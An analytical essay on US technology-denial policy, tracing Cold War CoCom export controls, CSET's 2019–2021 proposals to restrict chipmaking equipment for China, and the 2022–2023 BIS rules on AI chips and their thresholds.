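# Technology denial and the case for US export controls on AI chips

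## Denying critical technology to the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

Technology denial is the strategy of keeping a rival from obtaining technology that would strengthen it militarily. The United States now applies it to China by restricting the sale of AI chips, the processors specialised for training or running AI models, and of chipmaking equipment, the machines a chip factory (a fab) needs to make them.

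Technology denial and its main instrument, the export control, are both older than AI chips. An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless the applicant shows good reason for approval. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item as well as on the item itself. They matter most for dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian applications.

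Governments have denied technology with two aims. Economic warfare aims to weaken the rival's whole economy, since a poorer state can support only a smaller military. A strategic embargo blocks only goods of military value. In 1991, the historian Tor Egil Førland based a framework for analysing the Western embargo on the terms "economic warfare" and "strategic goods". The two aims are hard to separate in practice. A US panel on export controls pointed out in the National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987) that one official might restrict only items bound for weapons systems, while another would add computer-controlled production lines, even those making harmless goods. A third might add subsidised grain, because cheap food frees Soviet resources for the military.

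Either policy also harms the country that adopts it, and the economist Thomas Schelling based his 1958 test on this point. As the US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton quotes it in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (2025), the test is whether the measures reduce the rival's military strength "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them, including any loss of its own military strength. Applying the test requires estimating what the rival lost because of the controls, which proved very hard to do for the Soviet Union.

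### How CoCom worked

The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the United States its first peacetime export controls. That year, the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which eventually had seventeen members: most of NATO, Japan and, from 1989, Australia. According to Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of restricted technologies, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty because some governments preferred to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Members sought consensus on the lists and then applied them through their national laws.

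After China entered the Korean War, CoCom's sister committee, ChinCom, held it to stricter export rules than the Soviet Union faced, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. CoCom absorbed ChinCom in 1957.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception by showing that the item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to be put to military use. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of these exceptions each year. Under one, the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its partners, which had stronger commercial reasons, did the same. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, observed in *The East-West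 Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies* that trade with the East had always mattered more to Western Europe and Japan than to the United States.

Lind and Mastanduno judge that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo, which later crises pushed the US government to widen. In 1979 Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River plant, which Western firms had helped equip, and industrial machinery that had counted as harmless became a political issue.

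### Know-how, machines and products

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force of executives and officials to examine what export controls should protect. J. Fred Bucy, executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force, and its 1976 report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report. Separate panels studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. Gordon Moore, then executive vice president of Intel, sat on the solid-state panel. All the panels agreed that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most.

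The task force reasoned that a country buying a product could use it and take it apart, but that such "reverse engineering" rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. But if the country learned how to design and make the product, it could keep making it and build further advances on that knowledge, which the seller could never take back.

The task force therefore ranked exports by how much ability they pass on to the buyer. It put whole packages of design and manufacturing know-how, with extensive teaching by the seller, first. "Keystone" equipment was second, meaning a manufacturing, inspection or testing machine that completes a production line and lets the buyer use it fully. The clearest example is the only specialised machine on a line of general-purpose equipment. Products sold with detailed operating or maintenance information were third, because they convey some design knowledge,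 though it is usually dated. A table of seventeen routes of transfer placed turnkey factories, which the seller delivers ready to run, at the top and ordinary product sales near the bottom, just above undocumented proposals, sales literature and trade exhibits.

Under this ranking, the task force would still have controlled the few products of direct military significance, judging them by what they enable a user to do. It wanted the rest taken off the lists so that officials could concentrate on the remaining controls. The Office of Export Control was then receiving more than 200 licence requests a day, 20 to 25 of them for communist countries, and seemed to give routine product sales as much attention as transfers of know-how.

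According to the Defense Science Board, how long denial can preserve a lead depends on the kind of advance. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that engineers make in daily practice. A lagging country makes such improvements itself while also picking up what has become common knowledge, so the gap narrows with or without controls. The board's task force therefore wanted officials to compare what the buyer would gain immediately from a sale with what it would soon achieve unaided. They could approve the sale if the difference was small. A revolutionary advance breaks with current practice and lifts a country to a level that years of small steps might not reach. Controls can protect it for longer because few people understand it at first and their employers guard it. The task force wanted to withhold all key elements of revolutionary advances from communist countries and cut off any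 CoCom member that passed them on. It also warned that many evolutionary improvements, released together, can give the buyer as large a jump as a revolutionary advance.

The task force had little faith in promises about end use. Exporters could sell some restricted goods if the buyer declared a civilian purpose or accepted safeguards. For small and medium computers, the safeguard was an occasional visit from the seller's representative. For large ones, the seller had to keep staff on site and submit monthly accounts of machine use. Both safeguards relied on the seller to report its own customer. The task force thought such conditions might have some value for finished products, but could not confine know-how to civilian work or stop a buyer from making military parts on a machine capable of producing them.

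### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

A sale of manufacturing equipment in the 1980s supports that last point. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two batches of four computer-controlled milling machines that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold to a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied controllers and software. CoCom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. The first four machines had nine, but Toshiba Machine declared them as a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. The Soviet buyers used the machines to cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to track.

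Accounts give different dates. The Christian Science Monitor starts its account in 1980, King's College London lists the two batches under April 1981 and April 1983, and the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* places the exports in 1983 and 1984. These dates are compatible if talks began in 1980 and the machines shipped well after the first contract. Merton dates the discovery to 1982, which looks too early because the chronology in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990) dates the first intelligence to early to mid-1986.

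The damage is far less certain. The machines were worth about $28 million, and the alleged cost to the US Navy ranges from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton traces one figure, $30 billion, mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. The CIA officer who wrote the agency's account recalled that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more submarine funding, which is a reason to doubt the high figures. The Soviet navy may also have had another source of such machines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that French equipment of the same kind was already in the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno write that news of French sales persuaded Toshiba to accept an order it had earlier refused.

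CoCom's list already covered the machines, so a longer list would not have stopped their export. Two governments had approved the exports based on false descriptions.

### The 1987 reassessment

The Pentagon had meanwhile tried to put the Bucy report into practice. The report had asked for shorter lists of products, but the Pentagon drew up a very long Militarily Critical Technologies List, organised around fifteen broad areas such as software, sensors and computer networking. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the new emphasis on technologies widened US controls because the same know-how supports civilian and military production.

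A 21-member National Academies panel led by Lew Allen Jr., a former director of the National Security Agency, found that this list lacked any apparent priorities, according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of U.S. Export Controls*. The panel called Bucy's criteria "theoretically sound" but not always useful to the officials who had to apply them. It tried to write better criteria but gave up, and instead recommended restricting technologies with easily identified military uses, and only where the allies would do the same.

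The National Academies panel accepted that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had helped to modernise some weapons and that the West needed controls, but it objected to their breadth. Some personal computers and memory chips had become "technological commodities", produced in such volume and sold through so many channels that no government could track them. Foreign firms freely sold many low-level products that the United States restricted. Espionage, which export controls do not prevent, accounted for a high proportion of the significant Soviet successes.

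The panel directed some of its sharpest criticism at US claims to jurisdiction abroad. American law required foreign companies to get US permission before re-exporting US-origin goods. Most trading partners thought this violated their sovereignty, compliance was very poor, and the rule gave foreign buyers a reason to choose suppliers outside the United States. Extraterritorial rules had already caused one crisis. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European firms, several of which held contracts for a Soviet pipeline project. European governments told the firms to ignore the embargo and deliver. The panel concluded that unilateral controls made sense only as a stopgap during negotiations with allies, or in rare cases of critical national security.

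### How far behind the Soviet Union was, and why

Western analysts agreed that Soviet electronics lagged, but their estimates of the gap varied widely. A 1986 CIA report, which Merton cites, put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one. The Defense Department, using documents from a Soviet defector, calculated that the US lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The 1987 panel gave the West a general lead of five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

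Knowing the size of the lag would not show what caused it. The 1986 CIA report judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and put more blame on Soviet production and management. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* lists more specific obstacles: officials who feared that computers would weaken the state's control of information, feuding ministries, and customer support so poor that installed machines ran inefficiently. Soviet enterprises often failed to use the Western technology they did get. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle and 85 percent of design offices still copying drawings by hand. Merton quotes the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) on the military effects. It concluded that most observers thought Western technology had helped the Soviet military, but that there was "no agreement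 on the degree or significance" of the help.

Others credit the embargo with more. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite constant complaints at the time. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort and served on Bucy's task force, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years, though he was assessing his own programme. Merton finds the best indirect evidence that the controls worked in how hard Moscow lobbied against them. The KGB's assignment of roughly one thousand officers to stealing technology is similar evidence. Both show that Soviet leaders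 badly wanted Western technology, but they are weaker evidence that the Soviets failed to get it, since the CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied some 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

The evidence cannot separate the effects of the controls from those of Soviet failings, because both held back the same industries over the same decades and no comparable planned economy had free access to Western chips. The embargo also leaked throughout, so its record does not show what a strictly enforced one would have done. The idle photocopiers suggest that central planning held back civilian industry more than the embargo did. Denial may have harmed the armed forces more than civilian industry, since the National Academies panel found that the Soviet state met its military objectives by giving defence projects its best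 people and resources, and by building foreign technology into its weapons. The panel judged a full analysis of costs and benefits infeasible, which left Schelling's test unresolved.

### From the Soviet Union to China

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, names no target country and leaves each member to decide on its own exports, so the United States currently controls exports to China largely through its own rules and separate deals with allies. As during the Cold War, the most advanced technology is concentrated in the United States and a few friendly countries.

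Many other conditions are less favourable to technology denial now than they were during the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno note that trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom members' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies also disagree more about the threat; the Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, faces no direct danger from China. Chinese companies have also shown that they can absorb foreign technology and compete with it. They account for 80 percent of world solar cell exports, for example. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* argues, however, that organisational problems similar to the Soviet ones still hinder innovation and the spread of imported technology in China.

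If Lind and Mastanduno are right about absorption, China gains more than the Soviet Union did from each machine that gets past the controls, and is better able to replace what it cannot buy. By the same reasoning, China also loses more when the controls work. A Soviet factory that would have left a Western machine idle lost little when an embargo kept it out, but a Chinese fab that would have run the machine at full capacity loses all of that machine's output until it finds a substitute.

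## CSET's case for controlling chipmaking equipment first, 2019–2021

Between December 2019 and January 2021, researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, set out how the United States could apply technology denial to China's chip industry. Khan was a technology lawyer with a physics degree. Flynn, also a lawyer, had been the founding assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, according to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*. Like the Bucy report, their papers prioritized controlling manufacturing equipment over controlling most finished products. Khan and Flynn wanted the United States and its allies to withhold the machines that make advanced chips while continuing to sell China most of the chips themselves.

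### Lithography as a chokepoint

The argument starts from the cost of computing. Khan (2019) wrote in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that training a leading AI system could cost tens of millions of dollars even on AI chips, and orders of magnitude more on older or less specialised ones. Fabs typically made the leading AI chips at the 16 nm node or below. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

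To make such chips, a fab needs lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern. Each machine shines light through a patterned plate (a photomask) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist). The fab then etches the printed pattern into the wafer and repeats the process layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines use 193 nm light and place water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of about 13.5 nm, which they focus with mirrors because glass absorbs it.

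Fabs used ArF immersion for nodes from 45 nm to 7 nm and needed EUV for 5 nm, then the most advanced. Only the Dutch firm ASML sold EUV machines, at more than $100 million each. ASML also dominated ArF immersion, where Nikon of Japan was the only other supplier. Khan concluded that lithography was the main chokepoint in China's supply chain, meaning an input that a rival needs and that only one state or a few allied states can supply. In an endnote he linked this to "weaponized interdependence", a concept from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with authority over the central points of a global network can cut adversaries off from that network.

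Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, considered chokepoints most durable when the item is tangible, hard to copy and expensive, requires know-how that engineers gain only through practice, and comes from few suppliers. Lithography machines meet all of these conditions. Chip design software is a less durable chokepoint because users can pirate it, even though American firms held 96 percent of that market.

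Khan and Flynn had one recent example of a fab that lost its equipment suppliers. In 2018 the United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker accused of stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Khan (2020) recounts in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that the company had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Staff from the American supplier Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, engineers from other American suppliers and ASML soon followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. But a plant still installing its machines is unusually easy to stop, so the case is weaker evidence about fabs that already run well.

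Khan also thought that stricter equipment controls could have succeeded against the Soviet Union. He cited the CIA's 1986 report, which estimated that the Soviet lag would have grown by another decade without Western semiconductor technology. According to the report, Soviet buyers had acquired more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs.

### What US rules covered in 2020

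US export controls in 2020 were much looser than the CSET papers recommended. They did not cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used to train AI, and Khan found it unclear whether they covered chips custom-built for AI. Stricter rules for Chinese military buyers probably left out GPUs too. The general controls also omitted etching and process-control tools for chipmaking. Officials approved most license applications, including all seven for chipmaking equipment in 2018. American exports of such equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

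The rules on lithography had a gap that Khan's 2019 paper did not mention. They covered machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, but defined the smallest feature as the light's wavelength multiplied by 0.35 and divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles over which a lens can gather light. For the best ArF immersion machines, that gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, so the rules did not cover them, although fabs could use them to make 7 nm chips. The rules did cover EUV machines, and in 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China.

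### Why equipment had to come before chips

In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compared possible targets for AI export controls. He rejected controls on general-purpose AI software because companies already publish most of it for free. He thought existing rules could handle software and data for specific military uses. He considered chipmaking equipment the most promising target because it is rare, physically large and relatively easy to track.

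Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips until strict controls on chipmaking equipment were in place. If China could still buy the equipment, a chip ban would send Chinese customers and their money to Chinese chipmakers, which could use imported equipment to fill the orders. Replacing foreign goods with domestic ones in this way is called import substitution. Without that equipment, Chinese firms would find it much harder to replace the chips.

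His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. In his account, US controls stopped Intel from shipping Xeon processors for the machine in 2016, so China used its own SW26010 processors. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and Chinese chip designers had gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars in income that Intel had lost.

Flynn gives the wrong year and probably the wrong supercomputer, TaihuLight. Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had informed it in August 2014 that it needed a licence to supply certain Chinese supercomputer projects, and had then refused one. The notice in the Federal Register (2015) is dated 18 February 2015 and cites Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. According to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*, China had wanted the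 new Intel chips to upgrade Tianhe-2. The United States did not restrict exports to the Wuxi supercomputing centre, which houses TaihuLight, until April 2021 (Federal Register, 2021). Khan gives the correct year but also treats TaihuLight as the machine affected.

Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predicted that the 2015 ban would give China more incentive to develop its own technology (Xinhua, 2015). TaihuLight became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2016, sixteen months after the ban. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it usually takes longer than that, so the project had probably started before the ban. TaihuLight shows that China could replace Intel's processors in a supercomputer, but it is poor evidence that the ban caused the switch.

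Equipment controls also might not have prevented the substitution. Flynn suggests that a Chinese fab may have made the processors with imported machines. Khan writes that they may instead have come from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. If TSMC made them, withholding machines from China would have made no difference.

Flynn's reasoning implies that a ban on machines could also encourage China to make its own. He replied that existing equipment controls had not prompted much substitution, probably because the machines were so difficult and expensive to produce. This is weak evidence, because officials granted most licences, so Chinese fabs had little reason to look for other suppliers. The technical difficulty of building the machines is stronger evidence. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and needed another decade to make the technology viable for mass production, even with the world's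 most experienced engineers and suppliers.

### Estimating the effect on Chinese fabs

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, estimated how far equipment controls could shrink China's chip industry. Chinese firms had 15.2 percent of world capacity, measured in wafers processed per month. Their share was 3 percent on a "quality-adjusted" measure, which counts transistors instead of wafers to give more weight to advanced chips. When Khan and Flynn excluded all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below from the count, China's share fell to 10.6 percent of wafers and 0.2 percent on the quality-adjusted measure.

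The fall to 0.2 percent depends on the assumption that Chinese firms would lose all of these fabs. Khan and Flynn expected imported machines to wear out gradually, because export controls could stop foreign suppliers from repairing them and Chinese firms could not maintain them alone over the long term. They did not say how long this would take. The underlying data were also rough, because Khan and Flynn assumed that each site used all its capacity for the most advanced node it supported, even if that node was only planned.

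The estimate excludes foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. If governments exempted these fabs, the quality-adjusted share of all fabs in China would fall from 6.1 to 3.3 percent. More than half of the country's advanced capacity would remain, but foreign firms would own it.

### The decision tree

Khan's 2021 paper presented the argument as a sequence of choices for policymakers. The first goal was to slow the growth of China's advanced fabs by withholding lithography machines, other chipmaking tools, or both. Governments could also withhold photomasks, which a fab needs for each new design, and photoresists, which it uses up. They could stop American software firms from working with Chinese fabs, since designers need software adapted to each fab's process.

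The second goal, a backup if the first failed, was to slow Chinese chip design by restricting design software and licensed designs. Khan put this off because it could hurt American firms and encourage piracy. If either approach kept China dependent on imports, governments could pursue the third goal, controlling who in China got advanced chips. For all these controls, he wanted a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese fabs, because case-by-case review usually ended in approval.

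Policymakers also had to choose the node at which equipment controls would begin, and Khan compared four thresholds. The costs below are for the best chips that Chinese fabs could still make if controls began at each one.

| Controls apply at or below | Key equipment | Cost compared with 5 nm chips | Projected 2021 Chinese equipment market affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mainly ArF immersion lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
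| 28 nm | ArF immersion lithography and tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | EUV lithography | Less than 2 times | None |

If the computing for an AI project cost $20 million on 5 nm chips, the same work would cost about $100 million on the best chips not covered by a 16 nm control threshold. It would cost $260 million with a 28 nm threshold and $500 million with a 45 nm threshold. A wealthy government might pay five times as much for an important project, but it would struggle to pay 25 times as much across a whole programme.

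Khan called 45 nm the boldest option but thought 28 nm or 16 nm would be more sustainable. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already had substantial capacity at 40 nm, so a ban on new machines would barely reduce China's supply of such chips. A 5 nm threshold would cost equipment firms almost nothing but might have too little effect on China.

These cost penalties would apply only to users who had to rely on Chinese-made chips. A Chinese company that could still import 5 nm chips would pay the normal price.

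### Selling chips to civilian buyers

Khan wanted to deny advanced chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms working with the military, while broadly permitting sales for peaceful commercial use. He and Flynn favoured these sales because, as long as China bought its chips abroad, democratic governments could threaten to cut off particular users. The sales would also leave Chinese fabs with fewer customers and pay for American and allied research.

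On the last point, Khan compared China's chip subsidies of $15 billion a year with private Chinese spending on American and allied chips, which he put at "hundreds of billions of dollars a year". The estimates in his endnotes range from under $100 billion for chips consumed in China to more than $300 billion for imports, which include chips later re-exported inside other products. Even at the lowest estimate, spending on foreign chips would probably be well above the subsidies.

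The plan depends on keeping civilian chips away from military users. Khan noted that the US Defense Department used less than 1 percent of the world's chips and that the Chinese military was unlikely to use much more. A ban on military buyers would therefore cost exporters little. But for the same reason, diverting a small fraction of civilian imports could meet most military needs. Chips are also much easier to conceal and resell than the room-sized machines Flynn wanted to control, and the Bucy task force had already doubted buyers' promises about end use.

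To make such controls workable for AI, Khan proposed that exporters report who bought advanced AI chips, which types and how many. The reports would also cover resale between and within countries. Governments could then restrict buyers that used AI for military purposes, or that developed it so unsafely or unethically that competitors might cut corners on safety too. One of his examples was a foreign government using AI to search for software vulnerabilities to exploit in cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. The proposal covered GPUs, which general export controls did not cover at the time.

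Chinese organisations could also get around the controls by renting computing power over the internet. One could set up a shell company in the United States and use restricted chips in an American data centre without importing any. Khan suggested that cloud companies check the identity and plans of customers making very large purchases. The companies might also need a licence to serve a customer if exporting the same chips to that customer would require one.

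### The forecasts

In December 2019, Khan judged that China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years, or by December 2029. In January 2021, he reported CSET's estimate that China would not develop commercial EUV machines for at least a decade, and might never. A Chinese EUV machine in regular commercial production before 2031 would prove that estimate wrong, but a laboratory prototype would not, because Khan stressed that a commercial machine must also be fast, reliable and affordable.

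Khan and Flynn expected the Dutch ban on EUV exports to keep Chinese fabs from advancing beyond 7 nm "for the foreseeable future". In his 2019 paper, Khan predicted that a wider ban, covering advanced lithography, deposition, etching and process-control equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, would "eventually" set Chinese fabs back to the 90 nm node at best. He chose 90 nm because the Chinese company SMEE was developing lithography machines for that node.

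The 90 nm forecast is hard to test because it has no deadline and assumes that all three countries cut off all the relevant equipment. Chinese production at 28 nm on imported machines would not disprove it, but mass production below 90 nm on Chinese-built immersion machines would. This was already a possibility in January 2021, when SMEE was planning to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine. Khan expected it to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of leading machines.

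### Lost sales, Dutch refusal and retaliation

Equipment controls would cost American and allied firms sales in China. Khan and Flynn argued that if Chinese fabs stopped expanding, fabs elsewhere would eventually buy the equipment instead, because the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made. They quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that if his company could not ship to one country, it would ship to another.

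Khan still expected firms to have lower revenue for about two years. Using industry-wide profit margins, he estimated that they would lose $8.2 billion in gross margin under a 45 nm threshold, $6.3 billion under a 28 nm threshold and $920 million under a 16 nm threshold. He proposed that governments give the affected firms the same amount in research funding. His argument depends on allied cooperation, because under unilateral US controls Chinese fabs could buy from foreign competitors, as satellite customers did when the United States restricted its own exports.

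The Dutch government might refuse to join because ASML would bear much of the cost. In that case, Khan suggested that the United States and Japan restrict other equipment, such as atomic layer etching and inspection tools. He admitted that these controls would be more complicated and might not work for as long, because China was more likely to succeed in making those tools itself. The United States could also restrict American parts in EUV machines. He preferred an agreement in which all three countries controlled their own equipment, partly because the Dutch would be more willing to accept losses if American firms did too.

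The United States also had a more coercive option for controlling chips, the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 Washington used an expanded version of the rule to stop foreign fabs from supplying the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC complied. Khan thought the rule was effective but wanted to reserve it for major security risks, because it imposed US policy on allies and was difficult to enforce.

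China could retaliate by restricting raw materials. It supplied 80 percent of US rare-earth imports and processed nearly all the rare earths mined worldwide. Khan pointed out that after China briefly restricted exports in 2010, its share of primary production fell from 97 to 71 percent by 2018 as other suppliers expanded. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so a cutoff could do serious damage before alternatives were ready. Khan considered drastic retaliation against foreign companies unlikely because it would drive away investment and expertise.

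### From CSET to government

The CSET proposals gained official support in March 2021. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended in its final report that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and ArF immersion machines to China.

Khan later became a director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. IFP's *Saif Khan* also lists posts as counselor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department writes and enforces export controls, and as senior adviser to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Two other CSET fellows joined the National Security Council: Tarun Chhabra, according to Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*, and Ben Buchanan, according to CSIS's *International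 AI Policy* (2024). CSET's biography of Flynn lists no government post.

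## The October 2022 rules and their revisions to November 2026

In September 2022 the Biden administration announced a more ambitious aim for export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said this was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Under the old aim, officials could allow exports of a product once American firms had a better one. The new aim gave them no reason to raise a limit as technology advanced, so the gap between the best chips and the best that China could buy would widen every year.

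Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted both AI chips and the equipment to make them.

### What the October 2022 rules covered

Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and also scored at least 4,800 for computing power. The speed of data exchange matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. The computing power score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

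The equipment controls depended mainly on what a fab produced. Exporters needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew that it would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese fab. A fab counted as advanced if it made any of these:

- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface;
- NAND chips, which store data, with 128 or more layers;
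- DRAM chips, which serve as working memory, at 18 nm or below.

Exporters needed a licence to send chipmaking equipment, materials, software or know-how to a fab even if they did not know what the fab made. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for China to replace foreign machines with its own.

A separate end-use rule covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of computing power on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The rule applied to some chips that the main threshold did not cover, if the exporter knew they would go into such a machine in China.

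BIS also required "US persons", both companies and individuals, to get a licence before shipping, servicing or helping to supply equipment for advanced Chinese fabs, even if the equipment itself was outside US jurisdiction. The departure of foreign engineers had helped to stop production at Fujian Jinhua in 2018, and the new rule threatened every advanced fab in China with the same loss. According to *All In*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, the rule set off an overnight scramble for licences at the Chinese fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

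Finally, BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules, for AI chips and for supercomputers, and expanded an older one for 28 Chinese organisations, including the Wuxi supercomputing centre that houses TaihuLight. Foreign fabs use American software and machines, so these rules stopped companies such as TSMC from making controlled chips for Chinese customers. Equipment controls alone would have left a gap, because a Chinese designer that can order chips from Taiwan does not need a Chinese fab.

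### How the rules differed from CSET's plan

BIS adopted several elements of Khan and Flynn's published plan. It set the limit for logic chips at 16 nm, one of Khan's four thresholds. It applied a presumption of denial to applications for Chinese-owned fabs and reviewed those for fabs owned by American and allied firms case by case.

The largest departure was to deny chips and equipment at the same time. Khan had wanted to keep selling advanced chips to civilian buyers in China, partly to preserve the threat of cutting them off, but the 2022 rules applied to all Chinese buyers. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, made it harder to tell which items had a military use. The new aim also supported a general ban, since selling advanced chips to any Chinese AI company reduces the American lead in computing power.

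BIS also acted without the allies that Khan considered essential, and described its new licence requirements as "unilateral". It relied heavily on foreign direct product rules, which Khan had wanted to reserve for major security risks. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal overview in the American Journal of International Law (2023), warned that Dutch and Japanese firms could develop equipment that contained no American technology and sell it to China. Both governments reportedly agreed in December 2022 to adopt their own controls, but these took effect only in the second half of 2023.

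For most of a year, Chinese companies could not buy the best AI chips, while Chinese fabs could still buy some of the foreign machines needed to make replacements. Flynn had warned against this order of events. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that the bureau had not waited for the allies because even a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

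### Why the A800 escaped in 2022 and the H20 in 2023

Nvidia's A100, a leading chip for training AI, met both conditions of the 2022 rule. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold.

The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by changing one specification. For the Chinese market, it made the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but slower links of 400 GB/s. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. According to *Wafer Wars*, an article in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the two chips performed almost as well as the originals in practice, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China.

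In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test. It kept the measure of computing power almost unchanged, under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it had either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

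The second condition stops buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Half an A100 would have a TPP of only about 2,500 but the same density as the whole chip, 6.04, so it would still need a licence. BIS could not simply lower the TPP limit to 1,600 because this would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, according to CSET's analysis of the rule.

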